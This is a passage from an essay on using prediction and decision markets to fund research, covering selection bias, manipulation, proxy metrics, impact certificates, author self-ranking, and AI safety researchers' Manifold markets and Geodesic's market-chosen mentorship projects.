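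Dynomight also proves that changing the payments can't solve this if the organiser returns the money whenever the final price is below a threshold. Suppose two traders agree about everything that would happen if the project were funded, but disagree about how it would have done in the cases where it isn't. Those unfunded cases never affect their payments, so both traders should bid the same amount even though their overall views of the project differ. The lottery in Chen and colleagues' proof is based on similar reasoning.

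### Hanson's reply

Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, list this problem, "decision selection bias", among the possible difficulties, together with thin markets and incentives to bias prices. In his reply to Dynomight, he accepts that prices in the coin examples are badly biased. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then uses that information to make a decision. An organiser can therefore prevent the bias by avoiding that sequence.

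He suggests announcing the time of the decision just beforehand, measuring prices over a short period, and either publishing what the decision-maker knows or letting people who know it trade. If the funder isn't sure when she will decide, she can run a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* also gives an example of how the bias could reverse a decision. Traders know only a range of possible values for a company's shares if it keeps or dumps its chief executive, while the board will know the exact values before deciding. Dumping is better on average across the range. But traders assume that the board will keep the chief executive only when that is the better choice, so the price conditional on keeping is too high, and the market appears to favour keeping. Hanson chose this case to be as bad as possible, and most of the other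 relationships he tried did not reverse the market's advice.

Hanson and Dynomight agree that random decisions fix the problem. In one of Hanson's versions, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to decide. Traders then look at prices for that case, which happens one time in 36. Another version randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted. This gives an unbiased estimate of what happens without the proposal, though Hanson acknowledges that the estimate of what happens with it may still be biased. Random rejection also helps only if the funder can measure something about the projects she rejected. She can't measure the result of a study that nobody runs, whereas a company has a share price whichever policy it adopts.

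Dynomight and Hanson still disagree about how much a funder can trust the price without such precautions. Dynomight asked Hanson whether he was claiming that prices generally converge on the effect of a decision. Hanson replied that they converge on whichever conditional forecast wins bets, and that a decision-maker should use that forecast too. He did not list the assumptions under which it would equal the effect of the decision.

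A commenter on Dynomight's post partly defended decision markets, arguing that overpaying for coin B is safe only while it is unlikely to be chosen. Once further buying would put it in first place, a trader who thinks it is a bad choice has a reason to sell, because her contracts might count. The market could then pick the right winner even if the other options were overpriced. A funder could therefore trust first place in the ranking more than twentieth, but should be wary of using the prices of lower-ranked projects in the next funding round.

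Hanson's solution looks workable for a company with a share price and a scheduled board meeting. Grant-making more often follows the sequence he warns against, because funders check references, interview applicants and negotiate budgets after making a shortlist. A funder could do all this first, publish what she learned and then fund strictly by the price at a fixed hour. But some of what she learns will be confidential, and if she let her staff trade on it instead, they could bet on a project and then make sure she picks it.

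Leaving the decision entirely to prices also increases the reward for manipulating them, because anyone who can move the final price can decide where the funder's money goes. But if the funder keeps the right to overrule the market, traders have to guess what she knows.

### What the trials found

Optimism, a blockchain network, tried a version of futarchy on real grants in 2025. Forecasters traded play money on how much each project would raise "total value locked", the dollar value of the assets people had deposited in software across Optimism's group of linked networks. The market and Optimism's usual Grants Council each chose five projects, and each selection came with a grant of 100,000 OP, the network's own currency. The market's choices were based on the average price over the 24 hours before noon on 20 March, so a single late trade would have had little effect.

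After about three months, the market's projects had gained more deposits than the Council's, the main comparison in Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025). But Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the projects' earlier growth seemed to explain their later growth. The market may have picked projects that would have grown anyway, in which case it gave the funder little guidance on where a grant would make a difference. The analysis warned that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

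The forecasts seem to have been much too high. A commenter on Optimism's forum put the predicted gain at about $239 million and the actual gain at about $31 million. The commenter had voted as part of the Grants Council and so had an interest in how the comparison with the Council's choices looked, but raised some reasonable objections to it. The Council normally examines detailed plans for using the money, but this time it received only a list of projects. Two of its choices apparently had no way to gain deposits under the official method of counting. The commenter suggested that randomly chosen projects would have been a better comparison.

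The way forecasters were scored may have encouraged extreme bets. Optimism based 75% of the score on percentage profit and 25% on absolute profit (*Announcing Forecaster Rewards*, 2025). Taking risks made sense because forecasters could earn a reward for a large percentage gain but could lose only play money. The organisers also selected the projects with the highest forecasts, which tend to be too high, as in the film trial. Optimism has since proposed further experiments with futarchy, and it could learn more from them by giving grants to some projects at random.

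A blogger ran a much smaller trial, using play-money markets on randomised experiments he might perform on himself. He carried out two of the experiments, one on dividing work into timed sessions and one on vitamin D. In each case, the markets scored as well as a forecast that gave the actual result a probability of about 72%. That is better than guessing, but two results are too few to show whether such markets would help anyone choose experiments.

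The best evidence comes from a market that chose studies to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister and colleagues asked 162 social scientists to trade on 41 online experiments published in one journal. Traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. Of all 26 repeated studies, 54% replicated, and the average effect was 45% of the original size.

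The prices therefore separated the two groups well. Testing both ends of the ranking also gave traders more reason to bet against weak studies, since a trader who pushed one to the bottom could still be paid for being right. Fifteen studies in the middle went untested, so traders may have had a reason to exaggerate in either direction to get a study tested and their bets settled. To copy this design, a funder who supports only the top proposals would also have to fund some that the market expects to fail.

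Selection effects matter less for replications than for grants. Whether a finding replicates doesn't depend on why someone chose to repeat it. Holzmeister and colleagues also didn't need to know what would have happened without the replication, while a funder choosing projects usually needs to know what would happen without the grant.

### When the grant is worth more than the market

Chen and colleagues assume in their repair that traders care only about their trading profits, but applicants, their colleagues and their rivals also care about who gets the grant. Suppose the market correctly gives project A a 50% chance and project B 78%, and A's author would receive $50,000 if the funder picked A. With b = $100, she can raise A to 79%, losing $20.50 on average and at most $87. If another trader later pushes A back below B, the organiser cancels her bets and she loses nothing.

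The sponsor could make the market harder to move by raising b, but b would have to be about $244,000 for the same change to cost A's author $50,000 on average. The sponsor could then lose $169,000 to traders on a project that received $50,000, a risk few funders would accept.

Public markets also attract too little money for research grants to look safe from price manipulation. Asterisk found that the median market with a potentially useful question on Kalshi and Polymarket had about $42,000 of trading. Kalshi's early markets on COVID cases averaged $8,000. Trading volume doesn't measure the cost of moving a price, but a market in a specialised research proposal would probably attract less money than either.

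A lottery between projects limits what a manipulator can gain only if the projects' chances are fairly even. If the leader has a 95% chance and the other project 5%, taking the lead is worth $45,000 to A's author. If each project's chance is proportional to its price, raising A's price from 50% to 79% increases its chance of funding from 39% to 50%, which is worth about $5,600. But under this second lottery, the funder would pick the better project only 61% of the time, even without manipulation.

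A funder could also compensate people for their stake, so that they no longer mind which project wins. Chen and colleagues mention rules of this kind, which Boutilier developed in 2012 for a single expert with preferences about the decision. The payment has to make up for what the expert loses when her preferred option isn't chosen. For an applicant hoping for a $50,000 grant, the funder might have to pay almost that much.

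Hanson is more optimistic about manipulation. He argues that a manipulator's losses become profits for people who know better. In a model he published with Ryan Oprea in 2009, these profits encourage other traders to become better informed, so a manipulator can make prices more accurate. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter, some traders had a reason to push prices up, but prices were no less accurate because the other traders allowed for the bias.

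This protection works only if traders who were right are eventually paid according to a true outcome. An independent judge's verdict can partly replace that outcome, but the market's own closing price can't. Cancelling bets on unfunded projects further weakens a decision market. If a trader bets against an overpriced project A and pushes it below project B, the organiser cancels her bets and she earns nothing. She profits only if the funder still picks A.

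*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes similar attacks on markets that approve or reject proposals based on their expected effect on a digital token's price. A proposer can make the token trade higher in the market for "pass" than in the market for "fail" without creating matching value for its holders. The essay concludes that a secure version can't yet run without human reviewers screening proposals. Reviewers would be useful for research grants too, but Hanson's timing problem returns if they learn something after the prices are set.

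### When money follows a proxy metric

A funder who can't observe the value of research may settle the market on a checkable measure, such as citations. Applicants and traders then have a reason to raise the measure directly. If a contract pays one cent per citation, a researcher who holds 1,000 contracts earns $10 each time she cites the project in one of her papers. Applicants can also cite their own projects, and they may choose topics that attract citations quickly.

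Tying funding to a measure can make the measure less reliable, a tendency economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose a funder finds that citations were a fair guide to quality among past projects, and adopts them as the outcome for the market to predict. Nobody received money for citations when those projects were done. Once citations bring in money, some of the most cited projects will be those whose supporters worked hardest to get them cited.

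Honest traders unintentionally make the problem worse. If they know that a team is good at collecting citations, they profit most by including the citations it will gain through that skill in their forecast. Even a price that forecasts the metric perfectly can therefore lead the funder to choose the wrong project.

Optimism's deposit measure had similar weaknesses. It counts deposits in dollars, so it can rise with the price of a digital currency even if nobody deposits more. Other incentives can also change it. In a separate programme, SuperStacks, Optimism found that some exchanges appeared to keep more deposits than they otherwise would have because the exchange Uniswap was running its own campaign at the same time. Three months is a short time to judge a project, and a team could raise its result by paying people to leave money with it until the measurement date.

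The funder can learn how a metric moves naturally by measuring projects that received no grant. This doesn't reveal deliberate inflation, since researchers without a grant have less reason to inflate their numbers. An unannounced audit of funded projects would be more useful for detecting inflation, if the auditors can tell an ordinary citation or deposit from one that a supporter arranged.

### How much can the funder prevent?

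Disclosure is probably the easiest remedy. The funder can require traders to use their real names, declare links with applicants and publish their holdings. Other traders can then discount a price rise that came from an applicant's friends, or from someone like the General Electric employee who bought many shares in his own idea. But in a small field, disclosure discourages people from betting against powerful colleagues. The funder could instead check traders' names without showing them to other traders.

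Trading limits stop one person from moving a price far. If nobody may spend more than $20 on a project that opens at 50%, with b = $100, one supporter can raise its price only to 59%. But four supporters can raise it to 77.5%, and a fifth would put the project ahead of project B, which is at 78%. The limit also applies to honest experts, so one who thinks the project has a 90% chance can't move the price past 59% either. Limits therefore work best when manipulators act alone and many people each hold some of the useful knowledge. In specialised research, knowledge may not be spread that widely.

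Banning applicants from trading in their own proposals is easier to justify, because they can put what they know in the proposal. They can still ask friends to trade for them, or bet against competitors unless the ban covers every proposal in the funding round.

A larger subsidy makes manipulation more expensive and pays honest traders more for careful reading. But for a small research funder, the subsidy alone would deter a determined applicant only if it were far larger than the grants. A large subsidy makes more sense when a single decision affects much more money than the market costs to run, and when traders expect a verdict that manipulators can't influence.

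Using several metrics reduces the gain from inflating any one of them. If three metrics have equal weight, raising one by 30% raises the average by only 10%. But applicants will concentrate on whichever metric is easiest to raise, and the funder still has to choose the weights. If the metrics are only weakly related, like SCORE's checks on published papers, that choice could change the ranking considerably. The funder could instead pick one metric at random after trading ends. Traders would then forecast the average, and an applicant who inflated a single metric would usually gain nothing.

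The funder can also use the price only to choose a shortlist of proposals for a judge to read in full. An applicant who gets onto the shortlist by pushing up her own price then gains a careful reading instead of $50,000. If the judge also audits a few of the other proposals at random, and only those audits settle the bets, the shortlist doesn't affect anyone's trading profits. The judge has to read more proposals, and good ones can still miss the shortlist, but a manipulator would need to fool both the market and the judge.

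## Why would anyone put a new proposal into such a market?

A market can rank only proposals that someone has written down and shown to the traders. Open calls attract many proposals when there is money to win. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grant programme received 654 applications and funded 42. The programme rejected some good ideas because its evaluators couldn't study them in enough depth.

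More entries help only if traders can still tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose the worth of proposals follows a bell curve, and the correlation between price and worth is 0.3, about the same as in the Boomtown market. The highest-priced of 50 proposals will be 0.67 standard deviations better than the average proposal, on average. Adding another 50 from the same pool raises that to 0.75. But if the same traders read each proposal less carefully and the correlation drops below 0.27, the funder's top-priced proposal will be worse, on average, than if she had kept to the original 50. She therefore needs a reward that attracts good proposals without attracting many bad ones.

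### Showing an idea before anyone pays for it

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what an idea is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay for it. Patents partly solve this problem for inventors, who can show an invention and still charge for its use, but nobody can patent the suggestion that a question is worth studying. A market makes the problem worse because many traders have to read a proposal before its price is informative.

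In open research, the main reward for an idea is credit. A dated public proposal can show who thought of something first, but most of the credit goes to whoever publishes the results. If a student posts an idea that would take her a year to carry out, a group of five people could finish the work in three months. The funder may not mind, since the work gets done, but the next student will probably not post her idea.

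Ideas that are obviously good and quick to carry out are the riskiest to reveal. People lose less by revealing a project that takes years of specialised work, or one they never meant to do themselves. A public market may therefore receive too few of the ideas that a funder could test most cheaply.

Holding back the method protects the author, but traders then have little to judge except her reputation. Having one judge read the proposal in confidence protects her better, but then there is no market. Publicity can also help someone who needs money. Manifund, a website where people raise funds for charitable and research projects, compares itself to a common application form because one public proposal reaches many possible funders. People can ask for as little as $250.

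### What different rewards attract

Some rewards for proposers pay better for careful work than others. In the table, a weak proposal takes one hour to write, perhaps with a language model's help, and a strong one takes 40 hours. A judge would rate the weak proposal 10% and the strong one 70%. The weak proposal has a 0.1% chance of winning a prize and a 0.1% chance of succeeding if somebody carries it out. For the strong proposal, these chances are 10% and 25%.

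| Reward | Average pay per hour, weak proposal | Average pay per hour, strong proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 for every submission | $50.00 | $1.25 |
| $2,500 for the best of 50 | $2.50 | $6.25 |
| 100 founding shares, each paying $1 times the judge's rating | $10.00 | $1.75 |
| 100 founding shares that pay only for a rating above 50% | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| A tenth of a $20,000 payment if the work succeeds | $2.00 | $12.50 |

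A flat prize attracts spam because it pays the same for an hour's work as for a week's. Founding shares, which an author receives free in her own idea, have a milder version of this fault, since even a bad proposal has a rating above zero and so its shares are worth something. Paying only for ratings above a bar removes the fault, but it also favours gambles. If the bar is 50% and each percentage point above it pays $1, a proposal equally likely to get 10% or 90% earns its author $20 on average, while one certain to get 60% earns $10. A funder looking for a few outstanding projects may want this.

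Founding shares also give authors a reason to promote their own proposals. If the market pays on its closing price, an author with 100 shares who pushes her proposal's price from 30% to 60% gains $30 on those shares, on top of the $19 she makes from the trade. If a judge's independent rating settles the market, pushing the price doesn't change what her shares pay, but she still gains by making the proposal look better to the judge than it is.

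A listing threshold like the technology company's, where an idea needs enough backers before trading starts, doesn't pay authors anything. It filters out spam with little effort, but it also encourages authors to canvass their friends. Suppose a market has 60 traders and an idea needs ten backers. An idea that appeals to a fifth of the traders has 12 potential backers, while one that only four specialists understand can't be listed, however good it is. A funder could reserve some places for proposals that a single trusted reader nominates.

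Charging for submissions is another way to discourage spam. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) suggests an untried scheme in which researchers earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit papers. Each submission would require more credits when there were more submissions than reviewers could handle. Newcomers would get some free credits, so the organisers would have to check identities to stop people from opening several accounts.

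### Copies that split the price

The damage a near-duplicate does depends on how the shares pay out. If a judge rates each proposal separately, two copies of a good idea can both trade at 80%. But if shares pay out only for the one proposal the judge chooses, the copies must split one probability. Suppose three ideas trade at 40%, 35% and 25%, and someone submits a copy of the leader. The leader and its copy now trade at about 20% each, and the idea at 35% moves into first place. The author of that idea could have submitted the copy for this purpose.

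Giving authors founding shares also rewards copying, because the copier gets a stake in somebody else's idea. An organiser can merge duplicates and give the shares to whoever submitted first, but she has to decide how different two proposals must be to count as separate. Two projects may share a question but differ in the one step that determines whether they work. Rewarding only the first version also gives people less reason to improve it.

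### Who submits ideas that do well

A global media firm ran two idea markets that show where successful ideas come from. In the first, the firm asked 35 employees for ideas for a home device for children's healthcare. In the second, it asked 16 employees and 46 outsiders for ideas for a new service in a retailer's shops. Participants proposed ideas for eight days and later traded them. Outside experts' predictions of market share determined the final payments.

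Most participants submitted nothing. In the first market, 11 people produced 13 ideas. In the second, 18 people produced 73, and six outsiders submitted 53 of those. One person submitted 18 ideas. The platform's leaderboard gave points for ideas and comments, which may have encouraged quantity.

The researchers also mapped who knew whom. Both traders and experts ranked ideas higher if their authors could reach the rest of the network through few intermediaries. Authors with prominent contacts submitted and commented more, but their ideas were not better. Outsiders' ideas ranked higher than employees' ideas after the researchers controlled for other differences. These are correlations from 93 people, and the two measures of a person's position overlap a good deal. In the second market, the traders' ranking correlated at only 0.14 with the experts', so which ideas succeeded depended on who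 was judging. Even so, a funder has some reason to invite people from outside her usual circle.

Ideas submitted later in the eight days did better too. The people who submitted them may have taken more care, or they may have learned from earlier entries. If they did learn from earlier entries, people have a reason to wait, because revealing an idea early helps competitors. When the firm asked people why they had submitted ideas, about half mentioned prizes and two-thirds contributing to the firm.

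### Selling shares in work that a funder will judge later

Impact certificates give the proposer a claim on later rewards that she can sell in advance. She divides her project into shares and sells some to investors to pay for the work. When the work is finished, a funder judges what it achieved and buys the shares at that value, which is called retrospective or retroactive funding. *Funding for Impact, Not Intention*, an essay by supporters, argues that retroactive funding rewards people for delivering results instead of for being good at raising money.

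Suppose a project costs $2,000 and has a 25% chance of producing something worth $20,000 to the funder. An investor buys half the shares for $2,000. If the funder pays the full value of a success, the investor and the founder each receive $2,500 on average. This rewards the founder for her idea and gives the investor a reason to look for good projects.

The funder does less well, because she pays $5,000 on average for work worth $5,000 on average, when an ordinary grant would have bought it for $2,000. She could instead pay $8,000 for a success, which is the cost divided by the chance of success, so that an investor who owned every share would break even on average. But someone would have to decide afterwards what the chance had been, and everyone holding shares would say the project had been unlikely to succeed. Paying the full value makes sense only if investors find projects the funder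 would have missed, or if she saves enough on evaluating proposals.

Certificates can also reward harmful gambles. A share can't be worth less than zero, so an investor profits from a project that is equally likely to do great good or great harm.

### What investors paid for

The first sizeable trial started in March 2023, when Astral Codex Ten and the prediction site Manifold Markets promised at least $20,000 for successful projects related to forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and the organisers offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation. Only one project was profitable for its investors at those prices. The organisers then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, which brought the total to about $31,000. Some of that went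 to founders who had kept shares.

The profitable project was a course at the University of Maryland. Its founder, Max Morawski, expected about ten students and got 60. He had sold all his shares for $300, so when the judges valued the course at $7,500, his investor collected all of it. If he had sold only half at the same price, he would have raised $150 and later received $3,750. Proposers in such a market have to price their own ideas before anyone has tested them, and they can also price them too high. The founder of a news site about forecasts valued his project at $20,000, found no investors and built it with his own money. The judges later valued it at $6,000.

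Investors also misjudged what the funders wanted. They gave the most money, $8,000, to a project that the judges thought added little. An ambitious project to build an impact market in India was unfinished when it was judged. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Taking the median protects a funder from one judge's mistake but also discards one judge's insight. The blog's author offered to let the founder and his main investor wait and sell later for up to $10,000. He rated the trial four out of ten, while Manifund gave its certificates programme seven out of ten for 2023.

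In a larger round in 2024, the blog gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and let the rejected applicants seek investors. Munn (2024), in *Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs*, counted more than 50 proposals. Manifund reports that 12 reached their minimum, raising about $50,000 in total. The most obviously good projects already had grants, so investors chose among the rest. When interest was low, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. They left many thoughtful comments, though some found the mechanism very confusing.

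US securities law weakened the profit motive. Astral Codex Ten explains that the first round avoided the law's restrictions by selling only to wealthy accredited investors. The 2024 round let anyone invest but paid any profit as money for charity. Five funders agreed to judge the results in 2025. *What happened to impact markets*, a later retrospective on Manifund's work, gives no results from that judging.

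Manifund also ran a fund that paid $16,000 to 12 projects useful to the Manifold site. It offered to buy the projects' shares every month, but founders refused until the end because each offer covered only the work done so far. The best projects had received no money in advance, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

*What happened to impact markets* says that small trials "didn't pan out" because the mechanism is too complicated for the sums involved and skilled investors are scarce. Its author still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate charity on a large scale, and hopes that language models will make projects cheaper to value. For now, he suggests that founders set up ordinary companies, whose shares investors already understand.

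*The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (Sankaralingam, 2025) proposes a related market for finished papers. A conference would publish every sound paper, so authors could get credit for their ideas without winning a contest. Senior researchers would then invest tokens in the papers they expected to matter. After three years, the organisers would compare these investments with a score based on citations, use of the paper's code or data, and influence on other fields. Researchers who predicted well would get more influence in later rounds.

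In Sankaralingam's simulations, letting investors choose which papers to back, and how strongly, raised the share of high-impact papers found from 28% to over 85%. However, he set the simulated experts' skill himself, and nobody has tried the market at a conference. The market also depends on a proxy metric that authors and investors could inflate.

### Asking authors to rank their own work

Proposers know things about their work that traders don't, but they are tempted to exaggerate when asked directly how good it is. Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania found that people with several pieces of work may answer honestly if asked to rank them. His Isotonic Mechanism, first set out in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), adjusts reviewers' scores to fit each author's ranking of their own submissions.

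Suppose reviewers give an author's four papers 8, 7, 4 and 3, and she says the third is better than the second. The organiser replaces those two scores with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. In general, he chooses the scores closest to the reviewers' scores, measured by total squared distance, that are consistent with the author's ranking.

Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proves that an honest ranking is the author's best choice under these conditions:

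- she knows the true order of her papers;
- reviewers' errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every paper;
- her benefit is a sum over her papers, in which a higher score never hurts and each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before.

The last condition matters because a false ranking makes the organiser average scores that should have stayed apart. Averaging never helps an author who values high scores as the condition requires, but it can help one who only wants as many acceptances as possible. In an example from *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023), an author's three papers score 2, −1 and −1, and the conference accepts any paper that scores at least zero. If she ranks them honestly, it accepts one. If she ranks the best paper last, averaging brings all three scores to zero and the conference accepts them all.

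Su also proves that under these conditions no useful question gets an honest answer from someone with only one item, so a newcomer with a single proposal can't take part.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested the method in 2023. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, collected 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers. They adjusted one randomly chosen review score for each paper and checked how well the adjusted score predicted the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 19% to 23%, from 2.57 to about 2.0, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

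Authors' rankings were only modestly informative. The conference accepted 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest, and for 42% of authors the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one. Some of the improvement also comes from averaging scores. If an author ranked two papers at random, the organiser would still average their scores half the time, which would reduce the squared error by an eighth if the variance in true quality were half the variance in reviewers' errors. The experiment measured agreement with other reviewers, who may share the same mistakes.

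The rankings did not affect decisions, and only 59% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) respond to this and other objections from researchers. They accept that authors might favour papers by students who need jobs, or rank a borderline paper above a safe one, and that people could learn to exploit the system over several years. They propose using the adjusted scores mainly to direct editors' attention, and running experiments in which the rankings count.

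Critics also objected that authors with many papers benefit most. Su and colleagues show that splitting long lists by topic reduces this gap while still cutting overall error by about 21%. They add that only 24% of authors had several submissions, but 77% of the papers had at least one such author.

Authors could submit low-effort papers to lengthen their lists, which is the objection closest to the problem of spam. They have a reason to do so, because a filler paper ranked last can raise the scores of the papers above it but never lower them. If reviewers give a serious paper 4 and the filler 5, both scores become 4.5. Su and colleagues acknowledge the concern but offer no specific remedy beyond monitoring and better designs. ICML 2026, which received 26,600 submissions, is using adjusted scores in its decisions and running a randomised experiment on the effect of list length, with results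 expected later in the year.

A funder could use the same method for research teams that submit several proposals, but researchers probably know less about how their untested ideas rank than about how their finished papers do. Their rankings also can't be used to compare one team's ideas with another's. Asking each team only for its best proposal may be safer. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) finds that when a conference considers only each author's best paper, authors have reason to be honest as long as they never prefer a lower score. Otherwise, the method requires each extra point to be worth more to them than the last.

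## What happened when AI safety researchers tried it?

AI safety researchers have run several markets on their own field, mostly on Manifold, where people bet play money called mana. The organisers settled these markets based on someone's later opinion or on proxy metrics.

### Questions that would change a researcher's plans

John Wentworth works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In 2022, he looked for prediction markets that could help him choose what to work on and found that nearly all of them were about when AI systems would reach some level of ability. In *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*, published that year, he advised people to imagine a researcher's ordinary working day and ask which predictions would help most with it. If they came up with another question about AI timelines, he said, they had probably gone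 wrong.

His own questions were narrower. He wanted to know which recent papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, would look correct and valuable in a year or two. He also wondered whether somebody else would prove a particular conjecture if he didn't try. Such forecasts could change his plans. For example, if he expected other people to work out interpretability without him, he could work on something that complemented it.

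Wentworth thought good questions were scarcer than good answers, and he suggested a way to produce more good questions. Someone fairly new to alignment research would write questions about how they would rank various problems in three years, promise to answer them, and open a market on each.

Traders in this market predict a judge's later verdict. The judge is also the person who will use the forecast, so she doesn't need to worry that traders are predicting someone else's taste. Other researchers can rely on the price only as far as they trust her judgement. The forecast could also be self-fulfilling. If traders predict that she will lose interest in a problem, she may stop working on it and never find the result that would have kept her interested.

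### Four programmes and one judge

On 20 October 2022, a user of LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears, took up the suggestion. The user, tailcalled, opened markets on four research programmes and later added a fifth. In each market, traders bet on whether tailcalled will think that the programme has achieved something important by 20 October 2026. The table shows the June 2026 prices, taken from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of tailcalled's markets.

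| Programme | What it studies | Price | Traders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-Like AGI | How to make an AI safe if it learns much as the brain does | 22% | 20 |
| Natural Abstractions | Whether all minds converge on the same simple concepts | 13% | 31 |
| Shard Theory | How training shapes the values of people and AI systems | 14% | 22 |
| Infrabayesianism | The mathematics of reasoning about a world too complex to model fully | 10% | 22 |
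| Belief State Geometry (added later) | How neural networks represent uncertainty | 24% | 24 |

Wentworth had suggested ranking the programmes, but tailcalled understood that Manifold allowed only yes-or-no or open-ended questions, and that each person could create only five markets for free. A yes-or-no question about "something important" is a poor substitute for a ranking, because a programme with one useful result scores the same as a programme with ten. It also favours large programmes, which have more chances to produce a useful result.

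tailcalled, in *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved…*, promised to look for important good results since the market opened. Unless the answer was obvious, tailcalled would probably ask respected researchers for advice, such as Wentworth or Steven Byrnes. Natural Abstractions is Wentworth's own programme, so the judge might end up consulting its author. tailcalled also gave traders an opening opinion, which was that the programme seemed to be stuck and had produced no real news for about six months.

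One commenter asked how many important things the whole field would achieve in four years, since every answer depended on that number. tailcalled added up gut estimates for each line of work in the original four programmes and got 2.2 expected findings, to be taken "with a huge grain of salt". If those findings were spread evenly across the programmes and arrived at random, each programme would have a 42% chance of producing at least one. The June 2026 prices for the same four programmes average 15%. Traders may have seen little progress by then or expected a stricter judge, but it's impossible to tell which from the prices alone.

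Another commenter asked what would happen if a programme's researchers changed direction. tailcalled would count the change as an achievement if the programme had pointed them towards something better, but not if the new work seemed unrelated. tailcalled would probably ask the researchers which it was, giving them a say in their own programme's result.

The Natural Abstractions market had the most traders of the five, but someone who had subsidised it later regretted doing so. Traders hardly varied their stakes, and the sponsor was tempted to push the price to an extreme to see whether anyone was paying attention. Another trader considered betting up to 50,000 mana against the programme but first wanted to talk to the judge, tailcalled, about "their current feelings". This would have been sensible, because a short conversation could help a trader more than weeks spent on the programme's papers.

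This market's price fell from 27%, when 29 people had traded in it, to 13% in June 2026, when 31 had. Some of the fall would have happened without bad news, because less time remained for a result.

All five markets were still open in June, and tailcalled does not appear to have published a verdict on any of them. The verdicts may be a poor test of the prices anyway. If the June prices are right and the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that all five answers will be no, in which case they could not show whether traders can tell the better programmes from the worse ones.

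### Verdicts that answer a different question

Other people have opened markets on their own later opinions. Manifold's *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. The market's creator will answer no if somebody finds a practical solution, if solving the problem turns out to be unnecessary, or if researchers move on to a simpler part of it. At one point, 30 traders had put the chance of a yes at 74%. The remaining 26% covers both success and irrelevance, which would lead a funder to opposite conclusions about the past work.

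A commenter asked what would happen if the problem remained unsolved but the creator stopped thinking it mattered. The creator would answer no only on strong evidence, and would otherwise defer to people who still considered the problem crucial. That rule protects against one person's change of taste, but it also makes a yes more likely as long as the problem has committed supporters.

One creator has settled a market of this kind. In Manifold's *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should be the focus of the alignment community?*, traders bet on whether the creator would want the largest share of the field to work on aligning AI systems that do AI research. The price was 59% at one stage, with 19 traders, but the creator settled it as no. In a closing comment, the creator still called the subject very important but doubted that it could absorb as many researchers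 as interpretability. A trader could therefore have been right about the subject's importance and still lost the bet by overestimating how many people could usefully work on it.

More detailed criteria reduce such surprises. The Manifold market *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* covers an attempt by the Alignment Research Center to reason rigorously about neural networks without full proofs. The market's creator listed several results that would count as a yes, including a leading method for verifying machine learning models and a formal theory that a large AI company publicly describes as central to part of its research. The answer would also be yes if the agenda itself failed but work it directly inspired led to a comparable advance. This last rule credits useful by-products, but somebody has to trace where a later idea came from.

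### Nine proposals for three places

In autumn 2025, the AI safety startup Geodesic used markets to choose which projects it would mentor in the Mentorship for Alignment Research Students programme, a training scheme run from Cambridge in the UK. The team drafted nine proposals, divided them into three groups by who would supervise them, and asked the public to trade for about two weeks. It planned to run the proposal with the best forecasts in each group. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) announced the three winners in an update.

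| Group | Selected | Not selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *Goal Crystallisation* | *Post-training order and CoT Monitorability*; *Online Learning for Research Sabotage Mitigation* |
| 2 | *Exploring more metacognitive capabilities of LLMs* | *Salient features of self-models* |
| 3 | *Model organisms resisting generalisation* | *Detection game*; *Research sabotage dataset*; *Model Emulation* |

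Before Geodesic, Holzmeister and colleagues had used a decision market to choose which published studies to repeat, and a blogger had used markets to choose experiments on himself. Geodesic's belief that nobody had publicly used futarchy to choose concrete research projects therefore needs some qualification.

The organisers acknowledged that research has no single measure of success comparable to a company's share price. They chose five proxy metrics, which they said suited the programme and were good enough for an experiment, without claiming they were the best. Traders forecast each metric separately for each proposal, for a total of 45 forecasts. The programme began on 1 December 2025, which sets the latest date for each result.

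| Target | Result known by |
| --- | --- |
| A LessWrong post appears within six months and gets at least 50 upvotes in its first month | 1 July 2026 |
| The post gets at least 150 upvotes in its first month | 1 July 2026 |
| A paper appears on the preprint site arXiv within nine months | 1 September 2026 |
| One of three leading machine learning conferences accepts the paper within six months of its posting | 1 March 2027 |
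| The paper gets at least ten citations within a year of its posting | 1 September 2027 |

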